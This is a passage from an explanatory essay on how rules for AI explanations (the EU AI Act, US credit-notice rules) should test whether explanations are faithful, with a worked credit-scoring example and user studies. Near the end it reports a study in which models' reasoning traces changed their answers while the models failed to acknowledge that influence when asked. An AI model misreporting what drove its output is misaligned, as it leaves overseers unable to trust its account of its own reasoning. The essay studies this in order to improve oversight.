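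These positions are partly compatible, since unreadable reasoning could be common without special measures and still be easy to prevent. Researchers could test them by giving copies of one model example reasoning in different styles, then training each copy only for correct answers and tracking both legibility and accuracy. If the copies that started with clear examples stayed clear and were just as accurate, choosing the right examples would be enough to keep reasoning readable. If all the copies became hard to read, developers would need to keep encouraging readable reasoning throughout training, and to check that this made the reasoning clearer without making it less faithful.

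## What a legibility requirement should test

Laws already require some companies to explain their models or the decisions they base on them. These laws often require explanations that people can understand, but seldom specify how to check that an explanation accurately describes the model. An edit that makes a model's explanations easier to read can therefore help a company comply even if it also changes what the model relies on.

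### What the rules ask for in late 2026

Two relevant articles of the European Union's AI Act cover high-risk systems, which include AI for assessing credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, an online text of the law as amended in July 2026, the company that develops such a system must make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. The system's instructions must be correct and complete, and must state its accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. But the article doesn't specify how to test whether an explanation of an output matches how the system produced it.

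*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for this explanation if the decision rests on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already provides a similar one.

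An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed Article 13. The *Article 13* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review places credit assessment in the earlier group and medical devices in the later one. According to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Article 13 was delayed because technical standards and the bodies that assess systems weren't ready. Standards that are still unfinished could include tests of explanations.

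Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amendment appears not to have changed that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, says the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so it is unclear whether people can use the right before December 2027.

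American credit rules are more explicit that reasons must be accurate. A lender that refuses an application must disclose its principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this duty, requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

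In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars about these notices, including one on complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders must still give accurate reasons. That duty prevents a lender from leaving an awkward reason out of a letter, but not from refitting the model without that factor and truthfully reporting whatever the new model uses.

The same regulation used to include an "effects test" that could have helped to catch a proxy. Under this test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, whatever reasons the lender gave. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the bureau removed the test, effective 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the change in court.

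AI companies have also made voluntary commitments about written reasoning. When OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it said it had not directly supervised their chains of thought, because it wanted the text to remain useful for detecting misbehaviour. It also advised developers not to show the raw text to users. OpenAI accepted less readable reasoning in the hope of keeping it faithful, whereas DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning that people found easier to read. Outsiders can't easily check such a commitment when a company shows them only summaries.

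### Four kinds of requirement

A rule about explanations can require any of these:

1. People can read and follow the explanation (a readability test).
2. Someone who knows only the stated reasons can predict the model's output (a prediction test).
3. Changing a stated reason changes the output in the way the explanation indicates (a change test).
4. Anyone who edits an explanation or a model measures what the model relies on before and after the edit (a before-and-after test).

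Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear", which is a requirement for readability. The American commentary comes closest to requiring a change test, since the reasons a lender gives must be ones it actually used. But the lender doesn't have to state in its letter which way a factor counted or by how much, so nobody can run the test from the letter alone. Neither the commentary nor either of the two European articles requires a before-and-after test.

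This table shows which problems each test would catch:

| Test | Loss of accuracy | Shift to a proxy | Leakage | Explanation detached from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | No | No | No | No |
| Prediction | No | No | Often, if the reader sees only rounded scores | Sometimes |
| Change | No | No | Often | Yes, for the reasons tested |
| Before and after | If testers also compare accuracy | Yes, for the features tested | If testers also compare rounded and unrounded scores | If testers check the explanation against the results |

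The prediction test can miss a detached explanation that happens to correlate with the output, such as "cat" for the model that looked only at white fur. The change test examines one version of a model, so a proxy passes if the explanation names it and describes its effect correctly. A before-and-after test measures only the model, so testers also need to compare the results with the explanation, and they should compare accuracy across groups of people.

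### One credit decision under all four tests

Suppose a lender starts every loan applicant with 600 points. It adds 20 points for each standard deviation by which the applicant's length of residence is above average, and 20 for each standard deviation by which their car is newer than average. It subtracts points at the same rate for a shorter residence or an older car, and refuses anyone with fewer than 590 points. The two features have a correlation of 0.8.

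Applicants complain that a car is an absurd reason to refuse a loan. The lender removes the car feature and refits the model. The remaining weight rises from 20 to 36, a factor of 1.8, as in the earlier example with two features.

Suppose an applicant's length of residence is 0.3 units below average and their car is 0.9 units older than average. The original model subtracts 6 points for residence and 18 for the car, which leaves 576. The lender refuses the loan and must give the car as a principal reason. The refitted model subtracts 10.8 points for residence, which leaves 589.2. The lender still refuses, but the reason is now length of residence.

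The new letter passes the readability test more easily than the old one. It passes the prediction test too, because anyone who knows the applicant's length of residence and the formula can calculate the score exactly. For the change test, suppose the lender had the wrong address history and the true length of residence is average. Correcting it raises the score to 600, and the lender approves the loan, as the applicant would expect from the explanation.

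Only the before-and-after test reveals what happened. Each unit of length of residence now adds 36 points to a score, up from 20. The car no longer has any direct effect, but people whose cars are one unit newer still score 28.8 points more on average, compared with 36 before, so four fifths of the difference that applicants complained about remains. Comparing decisions would also identify applicants the lender would have approved before the edit but now refuses, such as someone with an average car and a length of residence 0.4 units below average, whose score fell from 592 to 585.6.

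The other tests catch different faults. Suppose the lender uses an AI system to judge from bank records whether an applicant's address is stable, and approves scores above 0.75. Applicants with a stable address score 0.9 if they have a newer car and 0.6 if they have an older one. Both scores round to "stable", but only the applicants with newer cars get loans, so the explanation fails the prediction test. The change test also exposes the leakage of car age into the address score. If an employee confirms that a refused applicant's address is stable and sets the score to 1, the applicant is approved, even though the system had already labelled the address stable.

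Or suppose a separate text generator writes the letters and often gives "insufficient income" as the reason, although the lender's model doesn't use income. The letter is readable, and if people with low incomes usually get low scores, it may even help someone predict the decisions. But raising the income on a test application doesn't change the score.

### Do explanations help reviewers?

An explanation could pass all these tests and still not help anyone make a better decision. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied this in two experiments with 705 people. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items with one of four kinds of support. The concept bottleneck models used six concepts, such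 as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of every ten.

| Support | Correct, emails | Correct, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the model's concepts along with its answer raised their accuracy by only two to four percentage points over showing the answer alone, and these differences were not statistically significant. The clearest benefit came when the model misclassified an email. People who saw its concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only its answer. The concepts gave no significant benefit of this kind for birds.

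People generally changed concepts in the way the designers of such models intend. With birds, they changed 33 percent of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5 percent of those it had got right. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Leaving them out raises accuracy on birds to 86 percent, a barely statistically significant improvement on the 79 percent for the answer alone. The people who remain may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, because leaving out the same kind of people didn't raise accuracy on emails. Still, a rule that only gives reviewers the option of correcting a model doesn't ensure that they will use it.

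A study of written reasoning found less benefit. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic questions like those in law school admission tests, with help from an AI assistant that answered five of them correctly. One group saw only the assistant's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning and could then press a button to see the answer.

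| What people saw | Correct answers (of 10) | Own estimate of correct answers | Trust in the assistant (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full reasoning, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The summaries increased trust but not accuracy, and they didn't make people better at recognising their own mistakes. With or without a summary, people were more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

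The poor result for full reasoning is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available, so Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b for the group that saw full reasoning and GPT-5 for the other two. They chose questions on which the two models did equally well, but the models' writing may still have differed, and only the full-reasoning group had to press a button to see the answer. Summaries and answers alone are easier to compare because both came from GPT-5.

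Bird concepts may have helped more because people could check them. Anyone can look for a striped chest in a photograph, and Bogani and colleagues had picked images in which every concept was clearly visible. But someone who can't solve a logic problem may be unable to find the flaw in a fluent solution. Requiring readable reasons will therefore probably help most where reviewers can compare each reason with something other than the model's text. For other tasks, Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking people for their own reasoning before showing them the model's.

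Neither study compared true explanations with false but plausible ones, so we can't tell from them whether reviewers would notice that an explanation no longer reflected what its model relied on.

### How strict a rule should be

People can hardly challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. According to a business manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. The explanation needn't be complete. A loan applicant who is given "length of residence" as a reason may realise that the lender has an old address on file, without knowing the formula or the other reasons. Experts can also find faults in a readable model, as the physician who edited the sepsis model did.

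Companies may produce whatever the rule rewards. A regulator who relied on ratings like those Bhambri and colleagues collected would favour tidy summaries over R1's original reasoning, whether or not the summaries were true.

A legibility rule could require reasons to be accurate as well as readable, as the American commentary does. This addresses false letters, but the lender in the example met that standard by changing its model. A rule against unannounced changes in what a model relies on would need the before-and-after test. A company could also keep the unedited explanation so that auditors can see what the editing removed, and write a plain version for everyone else, provided the plain version passes the change test.

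A strict rule that let companies use only models whose rounded concepts determine the answer might also exclude more accurate systems. The PartImageNet results showed that models with rounded concept scores can be far less accurate than an ordinary network. Defenders of strict rules can reply, as Rudin has argued, that simple models often do about as well on tabular data, such as credit records, so the same rule may barely reduce the accuracy of lenders' models.

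Where the cost is high, a regulator could require companies to publish how often the stated reasons predict the output, without setting a minimum. But applicants can't tell from an average whether the stated reasons explain their own refusal. If a lender's stated reasons account for 80 percent of its decisions, one applicant in five may get a letter that doesn't explain their case. The change test is more useful to these applicants because testers can apply it to a single decision.

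Better decisions by reviewers might make up for some loss of accuracy in the model, but the evidence doesn't justify expecting them to make up for much. If concepts improve reviewers' decisions by two to four points at best, a restriction that lowers the model's accuracy by ten points needs another justification, such as a person's right to contest the result.

Matching the tests to the kind of edit keeps the cost of testing down. Rewriting a letter after the decision doesn't change the model, so only the letter needs checking. If someone deletes a feature and refits the model, or trains it to write more readable reasoning, testers need to compare the new model with the old one. They should also keep some tests secret from the developer, so that nobody can train the model to pass them.

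### From image models to language models

Most measurements of leakage, meaningless concept names and the performance lost to rounding come from image classifiers far smaller than today's language models. Those figures don't apply to language models, which usually have no list of concept scores to round or correct. The shift to proxies probably does happen in language models, and a larger model may have more proxies available, which could make the new one harder to find.

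Testers can apply the change test to written reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting invented passages into the reasoning of three advanced models, across 45,000 samples. Hints in these passages reliably changed the models' answers, but the models systematically failed to acknowledge the influence when asked about it. Testers therefore have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, rather than ask the model for its reasons. This shows only whether the text affects the answer, and the model may have other reasons that the text leaves out.

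The prediction test also works on text, and other models can serve as the readers, as in Sivakumaran and colleagues' training with listeners. The before-and-after test is the hardest to apply because nobody can list everything a language model might rely on, so testers would have to choose features that matter for the decision. For example, they could submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and check whether the two answers differ more often after an edit than before it.

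The largest commercial models may respond differently to the training methods that Fel and colleagues and Jia and colleagues tested, but outside testers often can't check because they see only a summary of the model's reasoning. They can judge whether the summary is readable, but they can't change the original reasoning and see whether the answer changes. A rule that covered these models would have to give testers the full reasoning, a way to alter it, and access to the version of the model from before its explanations were edited for readability.
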